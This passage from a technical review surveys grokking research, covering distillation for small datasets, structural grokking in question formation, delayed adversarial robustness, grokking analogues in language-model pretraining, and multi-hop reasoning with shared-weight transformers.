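*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) examines a related design by Yıldırım, who reported faster grokking on modular tasks. The design keeps the lists of numbers that pass between layers at a fixed length, so they lie on a sphere. Its full version also normalises the output step, enlarges the scores, drops weight decay, and starts the embeddings as the waves that the network would otherwise have to learn. Comparing the full version with an ordinary transformer can't show which of these five changes matters,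 and *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* describes the acceleration as depending on how they interact.

Starting a network from waves gives it most of the representation of the numbers that it needs, so it has less left to learn. Fixing the length of the lists, by contrast, gives the network no information about addition and only prevents it from lowering its loss by making the lists longer.

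General restrictions can help on other tasks too. Leon tested seven mechanisms modelled on the brain, using sparse parity and a two-class task with noisy labels. The most useful was homeostasis, which regulates how active each neuron is, followed by a mechanism that removes connections during training. Neither mechanism contains the task's rule, so these gains are closer to better training than to a built-in answer.

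### A teacher for a network with too little data

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, used distillation to get networks to generalise from training sets that are normally too small. In distillation, one network (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher) as well as from the correct answers.

The teacher was a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition or subtraction modulo 113, using 35% of the table. The student had the same task modulo 107. In this set-up, networks trained on the answers alone failed with 25% of the table or less. The student's loss was

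(1 − s) × loss on the correct answers + s × mismatch with the teacher's probabilities

where s sets the teacher's share. Singh and colleagues softened the probabilities by dividing the scores by a constant first, which makes differences among the less likely answers easier to learn from.

| Share of the table modulo 107 | Without a teacher | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | late generalisation with weight decay; none without it in 15,000 iterations | fast generalisation with or without weight decay |
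| 20% | no generalisation in 30,000 iterations, with or without weight decay | fast generalisation with or without weight decay, though accuracy is better with it |

The baseline was reasonable. It used StableMax, which had already shortened grokking to about 6,000 iterations with 35% of the table. In the 20% condition, Singh and colleagues doubled the baseline's training time, and it still failed.

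The teacher adds information in two ways. It gives a probability for each of the 107 possible answers, whereas a correct answer only picks out one of them, which is about 6.7 bits. Its probabilities also reflect a training set of about 4,470 equations, nearly twice the 2,290 in the student's 20%.

The two tasks also share many answers despite their different moduli. If a + b is below 107, the answer is a + b under both moduli. This covers 5,778 of the student's 11,449 possible sums, or about half. Subtraction also gives the same answer under both moduli when the result isn't negative. The student learns from the teacher's outputs at the operation sign, which comes before the token for the modulus. Singh and colleagues intended this to pass on a general representation of the operation, but they don't show what the outputs at that position contain. If those outputs resemble the teacher's answers,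 they are often correct for the student too.

Softened targets can also reduce overfitting regardless of what the teacher has learned. A comparison with a teacher that had only memorised its training set would separate this effect from the transfer of a rule, but the main experiments don't include one.

Further experiments support the idea that information passes through the teacher's outputs. Singh and colleagues trained a larger transformer on both moduli at once. When the data for modulus 107 were below the threshold, it failed to generalise from correct answers alone, but it generalised when it learned only from two teachers, one for each modulus. With 25% of the data for modulus 107, its accuracy stayed below 100%, which Singh and colleagues attribute to an imperfect teacher.

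A network that had already grokked modulus 113 learned modulus 107 quickly when training continued on it, even without a teacher, but lost the old task. With distillation, it kept almost perfect accuracy on the old task while learning the new one.

The weight norm rose throughout these experiments, and Singh and colleagues take this as evidence against theories that explain grokking by a falling norm. The result shows that a student with a teacher can generalise without a falling norm, but not what drives generalisation in a network without a teacher. It also doesn't contradict the critical dataset size from Varma and colleagues, which concerns training on answers alone. Memorising a list of probabilities for each example should take more weight norm than memorising one answer, so a rule could start to need less norm than memorisation with fewer examples.

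### Wasted training or added information

Small speed-ups should be compared with carefully tuned baselines. Manir and Rupa first estimated that a transformer's delay was 2.18 times as long as a simpler network's. After they corrected the transformer's weight decay and learning rate, the ratio fell to 1.11. Poor settings alone can therefore produce a gap larger than Muon's average advantage or GrokAlign's advantage on addition.

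| Study | Baseline | Cost measured | Random starts | Circuit checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (Grokfast) | no weight decay; only the new method tuned | steps, clock time and memory | no spread given for the speed-ups | no, only distances between weights |
| Walker and colleagues (GrokAlign) | set-ups similar to earlier studies | epochs | 10 | no |
| Tveit and colleagues (Muon) | equivalent weight decay | epochs | several, number not given | no |
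| Wang (Muon) | three learning rates for each method | steps, computation and clock time | 4 to 8 | partly; the embeddings differed |
| Singh and colleagues (distillation) | StableMax; up to twice the training time | iterations | not given in the main text | no |

Grokfast, GrokAlign, Muon and embedding transfer all use the original training examples, so where they help, the network could have reached the same accuracy with less training than usual. GrokAlign's 20-fold gain on sparse parity is too large and consistent to be due to chance. For modular addition, the better-controlled comparisons suggest savings of a quarter to a half of the training time, because ordinary training with suitable weight decay is already fairly quick.

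These studies show that networks can reach high accuracy sooner, but this doesn't mean they learn the same structure sooner. Only Wang compared the frequencies in the embeddings, and they differed between the faster and slower networks. Networks can generalise without a long plateau, but the plateau may still affect which solution they learn.

Distillation and initializing embeddings as waves both give a network knowledge that the training examples don't contain. Ootani also did this by splitting a task into separate multiplications and additions. When distillation or wave embeddings succeed, that doesn't show that the network could have found the rule on its own with more computation.

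## Does late emergence occur beyond arithmetic, and in language models?

Researchers have reported late improvement outside arithmetic, including in two-step reasoning over made-up facts, English grammar, image recognition and the pretraining of language models. In the grammar and image studies, the networks already do well on ordinary held-out examples before they start to improve on a harder test, so it isn't clear that this is grokking in the original sense.

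### Two rules for forming a question

To turn a statement into a yes-or-no question, English moves an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. A network could learn to move the first auxiliary in the sentence (the word-order rule) or the auxiliary of the main clause (the structural rule):

| Statement | Word-order rule | Structural rule |
|---|---|---|
| The dog does chase the cats that do run. | Does the dog chase the cats that do run? | Does the dog chase the cats that do run? |
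| The dog that doesn't bark does run. | Doesn't the dog that bark does run? | Does the dog that doesn't bark run? |

Both rules turn the first statement into the same question because its first auxiliary belongs to the main clause. In the second, another clause comes between the subject and the main verb, so the word-order rule gives an ungrammatical question. If the training set contains only questions formed from statements like the first, both rules fit all of it and score 100% on new sentences of the same type. On out-of-distribution sentences of the second type, the structural rule scores 100% and the word-order rule scores 0%. The score depends only on the first word of the question.

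Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, found that transformers strongly prefer the word-order rule. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found that many learn the structural rule if training continues. They trained networks with 2 to 10 layers for 300,000 steps, using ten random starts for each depth. One task was forming questions, and another was rewriting past-tense sentences in the present tense, where the verb must agree with its subject rather than the nearest noun.

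When accuracy on the familiar types of question levelled off, average accuracy on the new type was under 40% at the best depth. It rose to between 80% and 90% by the end of training. On the tense task, it rose from under 50% to nearly 80%. Murty and colleagues call this late rise "structural grokking".

Most networks of intermediate depth eventually passed 80%, while the shallowest and deepest rarely or never did. Networks of all depths ended with similar training losses, so a poor fit to the training data doesn't explain the failures. Murty and colleagues attribute the earlier negative results both to unsuitable depths and to stopping training too early.

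This plateau differs from the one in modular arithmetic. The training loss stopped falling at around step 10,000, when the network had processed about 80,000 examples (8 per step), less than one pass through the training set of 100,000. It can hardly have memorised sentences it had mostly seen once or not at all, so the late change is mainly from one rule to another, although Murty and colleagues describe it as a shift from memorisation to generalisation.

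They also compared internal measures of the networks. The weight norm grew at every depth and was largest, relative to the number of layers, in shallow networks that never generalised. A more useful measure was how closely a tree-structured model, which combines words phrase by phrase, could reproduce the transformer's internal computation. It was highest at the best depth. But the best-fitting trees also came to resemble correct grammar in networks that failed to generalise, so a network can represent phrases without using them to form questions.

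### The structural rule forms early

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) found both rules in the same network. The researchers switched off some of its attention heads, without changing any weights, and looked for sets of remaining heads that followed one rule or the other. At step 15,000, the whole network answered 30% of the new questions correctly. With only one set of heads active, it answered all of them correctly, and with another it answered none correctly but still got all the familiar ones right.

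The search first found heads that followed the word-order rule at about step 6,000. It found heads that followed the structural rule at about step 9,000, when the whole network still scored only 5% on the new questions. Both sets of heads remained for most of the run, even after the network's answers mostly followed the structural rule.

The search for the structural rule used 100 questions of the new type, so it might have created the rule by selecting heads rather than found it. This is unlikely, because the search failed in networks with random weights and in networks whose training data included examples that only the word-order rule fits. In networks with one head per layer, the search found neither rule, although some of those networks generalised well, so the rules don't always occupy separate heads.

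With 8 examples per step, step 9,000 falls within the first pass through the data. The extra training therefore did little to create the structural rule in the networks where the search found it. It mainly increased the rule's influence on the answers, much as held-out accuracy in modular addition rises after the rotation algorithm has formed.

### When the structural rule fails to appear

Longer training doesn't produce the structural rule under every training objective. Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives over 300,000 steps. The language-modelling objective trains a network to predict every word, including those in the statement it is given, while the sequence-to-sequence objective trains it to predict only the question.

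Only language modelling gave good results on all the tasks. On English questions, networks trained this way averaged about 75% over five random starts, with some at 100% and others much lower. Networks trained with the sequence-to-sequence objective did much worse, even though they trained for just as long. Earlier studies with negative results, including the one by Petty and Frank, had used that objective, so stopping too early can't fully explain their results. Recurrent networks, an older type, also learned the structural rule with language modelling but not with the sequence-to-sequence objective.

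The training data matter even more. The networks in these studies are trained both to form questions and to copy some statements unchanged. The copied statements include centre-embedded sentences, in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, such as "The dog that doesn't bark does run". During training, the network therefore copies such sentences but never has to turn one into a question.

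*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) varied the copied statements and trained 50 networks on each version of the data. All the networks reached 100% on familiar types of question. Without centre-embedded statements to copy, none of the 50 learned the structural rule in 300,000 steps. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured that rule.

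This fits the result on objectives. To predict each word of a centre-embedded statement, a network has to match the main verb to a subject several words earlier. Language modelling trains it to do this, while the sequence-to-sequence objective doesn't train it to predict the statement at all. Ahuja and colleagues similarly suggest that sentence structure is the simplest way to account for all the words, even if the word-order rule is simpler for forming the question alone.

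Qin and colleagues also found that the variety of the copied statements affects whether a network settles on a rule. They counted the distinct sentence structures among centre-embedded statements:

| Distinct structures | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable training, but the network applies the structural rule only to structures it has seen |
| 5 to 20 | Accuracy on the new questions swings up and down during training |
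| 50 or more | The network reliably settles on the structural rule |

When the data mixed centre-embedded statements with simpler ones, the outcome varied with the network's random start. Accuracy on the new questions settled near 0% in some networks and near 100% in others, while the rest kept switching between the rules. Such networks may do well at one checkpoint and badly at the next, so a single late rise in accuracy is weak evidence that a network has settled on a rule.

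Qin and colleagues conclude that the delay comes from competition between parts of the data that favour different rules. Without that competition, their networks learned one rule straight away. Ahuja and colleagues also removed the long delay by adding 10,000 examples that only the structural rule fits. Their networks then generalised perfectly after a few thousand steps.

### Late robustness to altered inputs

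Image networks usually generalise to new photographs at about the same time as they fit their training data. But they can still fail on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes chosen to cause a mistake. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, found that networks can become resistant to these changes much later in training, an effect they call "delayed robustness".

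They created the adversarial examples from test images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in small steps that increase the network's loss while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. They repeated the attack on the current network throughout training. A ResNet18 network trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, began to resist the attacks after about 10,000 training steps. By step 200,000, its accuracy on attacked images nearly matched its accuracy on ordinary ones. These networks started with weights of normal size, unlike the digit networks in *Omnigrok*.

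Humayun and colleagues link the change to the shape of the function the network computes. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of its input space, and a border between regions marks where a neuron switches on or off. The researchers counted the borders near each example. The count typically fell at first, rose while the network fitted its data, and fell again as the borders moved away from the examples and towards the boundaries between classes. A small change to an image then alters the output more smoothly. The researchers don't explain why the second fall happens so late.

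The same movement of borders occurred in a transformer that grokked modular addition. When Humayun and colleagues delayed ordinary generalisation on digits by enlarging the starting weights, robustness also appeared late. These results suggest a shared process, but delayed robustness doesn't meet the original definition of grokking. Accuracy on ordinary held-out images rises without the long delay, and the adversarial examples don't come from the same distribution as the training images. A network can also respond more smoothly to small changes without having learned a new rule.

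The effect also does not always occur, despite the paper's title. With batch normalisation, a common step that rescales values inside image networks, it was absent or appeared much later. Raising weight decay from 0 to 1 delayed robustness on digits, whereas stronger weight decay usually speeds up grokking on arithmetic.

The measurement may also be flawed. PGD needs a usable gradient, and long training without weight decay can make gradients vanish through softmax collapse. A network could then seem robust only because the attack no longer works. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reduces this concern by reporting late robustness with AutoAttack, a stronger test that combines several attacks. It reports the effect in a digit network, a small language model trained on Shakespeare, and Pythia 160M, a language model trained on a large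 text collection, The Pile. For Pythia, the attack's changes were limited to a very small size, 0.001.

### Looking for grokking in a large language model

Grokking is harder to define for language models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which it usually goes through only about once. The model doesn't fit a small training set perfectly and then revisit it thousands of times.

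In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied ten versions of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights, saved at different points in its pretraining. They compared its loss on samples of the pretraining text with its accuracy on benchmarks in mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. They counted a sample as memorised once its loss fell below a threshold and stayed within 0.05 of its final value.

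This is a weak form of memorisation. In a check on the chemistry data, Li and colleagues used loss thresholds between 1.5 and 2.0. At a loss of 1.5, the model typically gives each correct token a probability of about 22%, and at 2.0, about 14%. A model reciting the text from memory would have a loss close to zero. They chose these thresholds so that 20% to 25% of the samples would count as memorised before the final version. They also acknowledge that the loss on a text can settle before the model reaches that text in training, which earlier studies might have called generalisation.

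Li and colleagues found no global grokking, in which a model memorises most of its data and then improves on most test questions together. Different samples met the memorisation criterion at different times. Benchmark accuracy began to improve steadily after enough samples had met it, and mathematics and code needed more memorised samples than the other subjects.

They did report local delays. They grouped training samples by when the model memorised them, grouped test questions by when it began to answer them consistently, and paired training and test groups with similar content. In four pairs from mathematics, test accuracy jumped after the training loss had levelled off. The delay was longer for samples that the model memorised later.

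The grouping creates part of this pattern. Questions are grouped by the checkpoint at which the model began to answer them reliably, so a group's accuracy has to jump around then. Likewise, the loss on a group of training samples has to be nearly flat after the checkpoint that defines the group. Only the order of these two events and the time between them are real findings. Even these depend on pairing questions with training samples of similar content, and that similarity doesn't show that the model needed those samples to answer those questions.

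A separate result gives better evidence that the model was still changing. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. After memorisation, samples from the same subject came to use more similar sequences of experts. Pairs of one mathematics sample and one code sample showed no such trend.

This change correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy, with coefficients from −0.93 to −0.98 for the distance between sequences. But the correlation comes from at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate. Li and colleagues didn't alter the sequences to test whether greater similarity improves the answers.

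### Does a late benchmark gain count as grokking?

A benchmark score that rises after the training loss levels off doesn't meet the original definition of grokking, which requires a near-perfect fit to the training data. A language model's loss levels off well above zero, partly because nobody can predict every next word, so a flat loss doesn't mean the model has fitted its data.

The benchmark also measures a different task from the one the model trains on. The direct counterpart of held-out accuracy would be the loss on new text. When a model goes through its data only once, the training loss already measures this, because the loss on each batch is computed before the model learns from it. There is therefore almost no gap between fitting and generalising on the training task.

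Before scoring OLMoE on the benchmarks, Li and colleagues gave each version of the model a short extra round of training so that it could follow instructions. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* objects that the gains may therefore not come from pretraining alone. It also criticises Li and colleagues for defining grokking by the training loss, without a validation set.

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* tries to create a closer equivalent of training and held-out data. It uses BLiMP, a test made up of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Anna wrote the letter" and "Anna written the letter". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

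The researchers trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights for 2,000 steps on web text. In each sentence, they identified the shortest phrase containing the grammatical contrast and the context needed to judge it. If either version of the phrase appeared word for word in the training text, they counted the pair as exposed, and otherwise as unexposed. The delay is the number of steps between reaching 80% accuracy on the exposed pairs and reaching it on the unexposed ones.

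For five types of grammar, the exposed pairs reached 80% before the others. The delay was short for one kind of subject-verb agreement and longer for irregular verb forms. In at least two of three training runs for each type, the delay was longer than almost all the delays in 1,000 random divisions of the same pairs. The researchers had excluded types that the models learned too quickly or didn't learn within 2,000 steps, and then dropped a sixth type because it had no delay, so the study doesn't show how common such delays are.

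The random divisions rule out group size as the cause, but not sentence difficulty. Phrases that appear in web text probably contain more common words, so a model might judge them correctly sooner even without having seen those exact phrases. A pair also counts as exposed if its phrase appears only near the end of the 2,000 steps, after the model may already have learned to judge it.

The models' internal representations changed during the delay. A direction calculated from exposed sentences became better at separating grammatical from ungrammatical unexposed sentences. The differences between correct and incorrect sentences also spread over more independent directions, whereas in modular arithmetic the embeddings settle into fewer. This suggests that the models gradually learned grammar that transfers between phrases. The result is only an analogue of grokking, as the paper's title states,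 because the models never fitted a fixed set of sentences before they began to generalise.

### How much does this matter in practice?

If longer training on the same data reliably gave networks new structure, developers could make up for a shortage of text by repeating what they have. Richard Baraniuk, who co-wrote the study on delayed robustness, suggests something similar in *Training Neural Networks to Grok*, in Communications of the ACM. He compares networks to people who need 10,000 hours of practice to become experts, and says a network may need more repetition to master a task. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) presents continued training as a new way to protect networks against adversarial attacks.

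Jeffares and van der Schaar, by contrast, write that attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings have been unsuccessful, and that it isn't a practical concern for developers of leading models. They argue that researchers have had to greatly enlarge the starting weights to induce it on data other than small algorithmic tasks. They accept that robustness and out-of-distribution accuracy can improve after ordinary validation accuracy has levelled off, but treat these results as extensions of the original idea. They consider grokking useful mainly for testing general theories of learning, and for by-products such as the discovery of rounding problems in the softmax.

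The evidence supports them on grokking as Power and colleagues first described it. The two pretraining studies found delays only by defining grokking differently. But ordinary validation accuracy can be a poor guide to when to stop training. In the grammar experiments, it levelled off long before the networks could form the new type of question.

The case for repeating scarce text is weaker. Murty and colleagues trained networks for 24 passes through 100,000 examples, and many learned the structural rule. Qin and colleagues found that no network learned it from data without centre-embedded sentences, despite equally long training. A different mixture of sentences solved the problem. Repetition therefore helped only where the text contained evidence for the rule. Neither pretraining study tests repetition at scale, since OLMoE was trained on its text only about once and the BLiMP study covers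 only the first 2,000 steps.

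## Does a network that groks learn a rule it can reuse?

Suppose a network learns that Anna's mother is Beth and that Beth was born in Oslo. If it has also learned how to combine two facts, it can work out that Anna's mother was born in Oslo. A reusable rule would let it do this with any two facts that fit together, including facts it has never combined with others.

Modular addition is a poor test of whether a network learns a reusable rule. Even in unseen sums, the rotation algorithm only handles numbers that the network has practised adding in many training sums. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, built a stricter test from made-up facts.

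### Practised and isolated facts

Wang and colleagues generated 2,000 entities, which can stand for people and places, and 200 relations, which can stand for "mother" or "born in". They linked each entity to others through 20 random relations, which gave 40,000 single facts. Each entity and each relation was one token. For example, the single facts "Anna, mother → Beth" and "Beth, born in → Oslo" together answer the two-step question "Anna, mother, born in → ?". The network has to answer "Oslo" without writing "Beth" first.

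The training set contained all 40,000 single facts. For 38,000 of them, the practised facts, it also contained two-step examples that used them (273,600 examples in the main run). The other 2,000 facts were isolated, meaning that the network saw them only on their own. Both tests ask where Anna's mother was born, and the training set never contains that two-step question:

| Test | What the training set contains |
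|---|---|
| In-distribution | Both single facts, and other two-step examples that use them, such as "Anna's mother works in Rome" and "Carl's teacher was born in Oslo" (Carl's teacher is also Beth) |
| Out-of-distribution | Both single facts, but no two-step example that uses either of them |

### Composition and comparison

The eight-layer transformer fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on the in-distribution test never exceeded 9.2%. It came close to 100% after roughly 700,000 steps, about 50 times as many. Accuracy on the out-of-distribution test stayed at zero, even when Wang and colleagues extended training to 2 million steps.

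How quickly the network generalised depended on the ratio of two-step training examples to practised facts, which was 7.2 in this run. At a ratio of 18, in-distribution accuracy reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data. When Wang and colleagues held the ratio at 9 and changed the number of entities, the delay, measured in epochs, stayed about the same. They conclude that the distribution of the training data matters, rather than its size, and present this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size.

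The two ideas are easier to reconcile than that suggests, because the ratio also measures coverage. Each entity has about 19 practised facts, so the 38,000 practised facts can form about 722,000 two-step questions. The training set contains about 38% of these at a ratio of 7.2 and about 95% at a ratio of 18. The result therefore resembles the coverage thresholds in arithmetic. Adding entities enlarges the training set but also gives the network more facts to store.

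Wang and colleagues also trained transformers to compare two entities, such as concluding that Anna is younger than Beth if Anna is 30 and Beth is 60. There were 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, and 10% of the single facts were isolated. The transformer again generalised long after it had fitted its training data, but this time it succeeded on both tests. It could compare two ages even if it had never used either in a comparison during training.

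In a harder version, the training set left out some entities' ages and gave only comparisons, such as "Anna is younger than Carl". The transformer correctly answered 99.3% of questions about pairs of such entities, and it had inferred most of the missing ages. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading language models at the time, scored at most 37.3% with the facts in their prompts, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The transformer had trained at length on this one task, so the gap is weak evidence about language models in general. The inferred ages are better evidence that it learned a reusable rule, because the training set never stated them.

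### Why composition needs two copies of a fact

To find out why one task generalised further than the other, Wang and colleagues looked inside the networks with two methods. The logit lens uses the network's own output table to convert an internal state into the token it most resembles. Causal tracing replaces one internal state with the state from a slightly different question and checks whether the answer changes. After grokking, the network answered the two-step question as follows:

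1. The lower layers, up to layer 5, look up Anna's mother and hold the result, Beth, at the position of the word "mother".
2. The upper layers combine Beth with "born in" and look up Oslo.

In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights, so the upper layers can't use a fact that is stored only in the lower ones. They need their own copy of "Beth, born in → Oslo". Training pushes the network to store that copy only if the fact occurs as the second step of a training example. If the fact appears only on its own, the network still identifies Beth, but its upper layers don't contain her birthplace.

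Comparison doesn't have this problem because neither lookup depends on the other. The lower layers look up both ages in parallel, and the upper layers only compare them. The network therefore needs only one copy of each fact, and it stores isolated facts in the same place as practised ones.

The first lookup developed early. Layer 5 already held Beth when the network had just fitted its training data, but this state had very little influence on the answer. Its influence grew during the long delay, which suggests that the network was building the second lookup then. Until then, it probably answered most two-step training questions from memory.

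Wang and colleagues explain the change with Varma and colleagues' account of circuit efficiency, in which weight decay favours the more efficient solution. They roughly measure a solution's efficiency by how few facts it has to store. Memorising everything means storing 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-step answers. The two-step circuit stores the 40,000 single facts and a second copy of at most 38,000 of them, about a quarter as many entries.

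The same count explains why longer training didn't help with isolated facts. A second copy of those 2,000 facts would require the network to store more without lowering the training loss, because no training example requires it. Neither the gradient nor weight decay pushes the network to make that copy, however long training lasts.

### Only the second step fails

Both facts are isolated in Wang and colleagues' out-of-distribution test. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested the two steps separately. When only "Anna, mother → Beth" was isolated, the network eventually answered correctly, though later than on the in-distribution test. When "Beth, born in → Oslo" was isolated, it always failed.

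A transformer reads from left to right, so its internal state after "Anna, mother" is the same whether or not "born in" follows. Learning the single fact therefore shapes the state that the two-step question uses. Ye and colleagues found that the states for Beth from isolated facts gradually became similar to those from practised facts, and accuracy rose with this similarity. This happened when 80% of the facts were practised, but not when 50% or 30% were.

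They also never used some facts as the second step in training examples, though they still used them as the first. The network failed on questions that needed these facts as the second step and did as well as before on the others. It therefore needed practice using a fact as the second step, even when it had already practiced combining that fact as the first.

### Sharing weights across layers

If the upper layers fail because they lack a copy of the facts, they should succeed once they can use the facts in the lower layers. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the last four layers of the transformer the same weights as the first four. The network then also generalised to isolated facts, though much more slowly than on the in-distribution test.

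*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) passed the input through the same four layers one, two, four or eight times. With one pass, which makes the network an ordinary transformer, it failed completely at combining isolated facts. It learned to combine them in about 7,000 epochs with two passes and about 2,000 with four. An ordinary transformer with eight layers, which does as much computation as two passes through four, never succeeded, so the gain came from sharing the weights rather than from the extra computation.

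In the four-pass network, accuracy on isolated facts rose only once in-distribution accuracy was nearly perfect. As in the grammar experiments, longer training added an ability after ordinary held-out accuracy had levelled off, but only in a network whose design made each fact available at both steps.

Shared weights help only if the network's internal state for Beth resembles the input for Beth, since the same layers process both. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity between the state at layer 5, where the second pass begins, and the state at layer 1. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the similarity was about 0 in an ordinary transformer and 0.81 in one with shared weights.

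Zhang and colleagues found the same failure as Ye and colleagues in ordinary transformers, with accuracy near chance whenever the second fact was isolated. Networks with shared weights did much better, but the gain varied:

| Network and data | Only the second fact isolated | Both facts isolated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, made-up facts | 97% | 84% |
| Llama design, made-up facts | 83% | 54% |
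| GPT-2 design, sentences from Wikidata | 79% | 66% |
| Llama design, sentences from Wikidata | 74% | 62% |

All four networks scored at least 99% on the in-distribution test, so that test would not have revealed the differences between them.

Zhang and colleagues also took an ordinary transformer after normal training and continued to train only its upper layers on isolated facts, giving those layers internal states for "Beth" and "born in" instead of the tokens. Accuracy on the failing tests rose substantially, although the extra training included no two-step questions. This is strong evidence that the upper layers had lacked the facts in a usable form.

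### The same curve without the intermediate step

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, asked whether the long training gives a network anything that better data couldn't. They used transformers with shared weights and the same kind of made-up facts, at a ratio of 18. With the usual training set, a network fitted its data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, its middle layers began to produce Beth on questions about isolated facts. The answers to these questions became reliably correct only at about step 1,000,000.

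He and colleagues then added two-step examples that paired each isolated fact needed in the test with a practised fact. They did this for both positions but never included the test questions. Within 300,000 training steps, the network reached the same kind of solution, and Beth appeared in the middle layers every time it answered a test question correctly.

On questions about practised facts, the networks followed the same path whether or not they had gone through the long delay. He and colleagues conclude that this path forms early for practised facts and that the long training gradually connects the isolated facts to it, so grokking doesn't create a new way of reasoning.

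This conclusion needs two qualifications. First, at a ratio of 18, the training set contains nearly all combinations of practised facts, so there is little in-distribution delay to explain. The result is therefore compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that the second lookup formed during the delay at a ratio of 9. Second, the extra examples turn isolated facts into practised ones, so the faster network solves an easier problem. A developer who can write such examples still doesn't need to wait for the network to learn without them.

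In another run, He and colleagues added examples only for the isolated facts needed as a second step. Accuracy again rose long after the network had fitted its training data, so the curve looked like grokking. But the middle layers did not produce Beth on the way to the answer. He and colleagues call this "fake grokking".

The logit lens alone can't prove that Beth was absent, since a network might represent her in a form that the method can't detect. The order in which the steps become readable can also be misleading. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes work in which the answer became readable in earlier layers than the intermediate entity. How these networks handled new facts is better evidence that they had learned something different.

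### Teaching the network new facts

He and colleagues gave the trained networks 2,000 new facts about the existing entities. The networks continued training on the new facts, on 8,000 of the old facts, and on two-step examples that used only those old facts. No training example combined a new fact with any other fact.

Suppose one new fact is that Anna's dentist is Beth. A network with the intended circuit could quickly answer where Anna's dentist was born, because the new fact supplies the first step and the network already stores the second, "Beth, born in → Oslo". Suppose instead that the new fact is that Beth studied in Rome. Asked where Anna's mother studied, the same network identified the mother as Beth but failed to reach Rome. Networks with "fake grokking" memorised the new facts but didn't learn to combine them with old ones.

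So even a network with shared weights and the intended circuit didn't have a rule it could apply immediately to any fact. He and colleagues write that the network would need either another long period of training or many more examples that use the new facts. This fits the earlier training runs, in which isolated facts also took a long time to become usable as a second step.

The experiments covered only transformers with shared weights and a few ways of adding examples, so it isn't known how often accuracy rises late without the intended circuit. But one such case is enough to show that the accuracy curve doesn't identify the mechanism.

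### Real questions from Wikipedia

Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, tried to produce grokking on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. The original data have only about one two-step question for every two facts, so Abramov and colleagues used language models to generate more of both. For comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country, they expanded 120 facts and 60 questions to 1,000 facts and 8,000 questions. For composition questions, they expanded 200 facts and 100 questions to 800 facts and 5,000 questions.

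They then trained a small transformer from scratch for up to about 300,000 steps. The table gives its accuracy when the facts were written in a short, fixed format:

| Training data | Comparison, in-distribution | Comparison, out-of-distribution | Composition, in-distribution | Composition, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 59% | – | 3% |
| With generated facts and questions | 100% | 96% | 93% | 7% |

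The paper's headline accuracy of 95% to 100% therefore applies to comparison. On composition, the network learned to combine facts it had combined in training, but hardly any others. Wang and colleagues found the same divide with made-up facts, and like them, Abramov and colleagues used an ordinary transformer without shared weights.

The 59% on comparison is also not far above the 50% or so that guessing would give on a yes-or-no question. The results are the best of three runs, although Abramov and colleagues report that the runs differed by only one or two percentage points. When the facts came as full paragraphs, the network learned more slowly and its out-of-distribution gains were modest.

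Some of the generated facts were false. Abramov and colleagues argue that false facts can still help, because the network has to rely on how facts connect rather than on familiar answers. A false birthplace for Anna's mother, Beth, could teach a network to follow the link from Anna to her mother's birthplace, but the network would then give the wrong city. They acknowledge that training on false facts could distort real knowledge and would be unacceptable in fields such as medicine.

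### What a claim of abstraction needs

High accuracy on ordinary held-out questions shows that a network can form new combinations of facts it has practised combining. To show that it has learned the rule separately from those facts, researchers need further tests:

- **Isolated facts in each position.** Testing the two steps separately shows whether the network can use a fact only where it has practised using it.
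- **Swapping the intermediate result.** If the network really uses Beth to reach the answer, replacing her with someone else should change the answer accordingly.
- **New facts.** After training, the network learns a fact on its own and then has to use it in a two-step question.
- **Longer chains.** A network that can repeat a step should be able to answer questions with more steps than any in its training set.

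Ye and colleagues did the swap on ordinary transformers. They took the internal state for Beth from a question about Anna's mother and inserted it while the network processed another question, such as where Carl's sister works. If the network then answered with Beth's workplace, the state represented Beth in a form that other questions could use. The swap worked in the middle layers once the network had generalised, but almost never while it was only memorising.

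A network can contain the intermediate result long before it can use it in new combinations, so being able to read that result isn't enough to show that the network has learned a reusable rule. With the logit lens, Ye and colleagues could already identify Beth in 92% of cases involving practised facts during memorisation, when the network still failed on most unseen questions.

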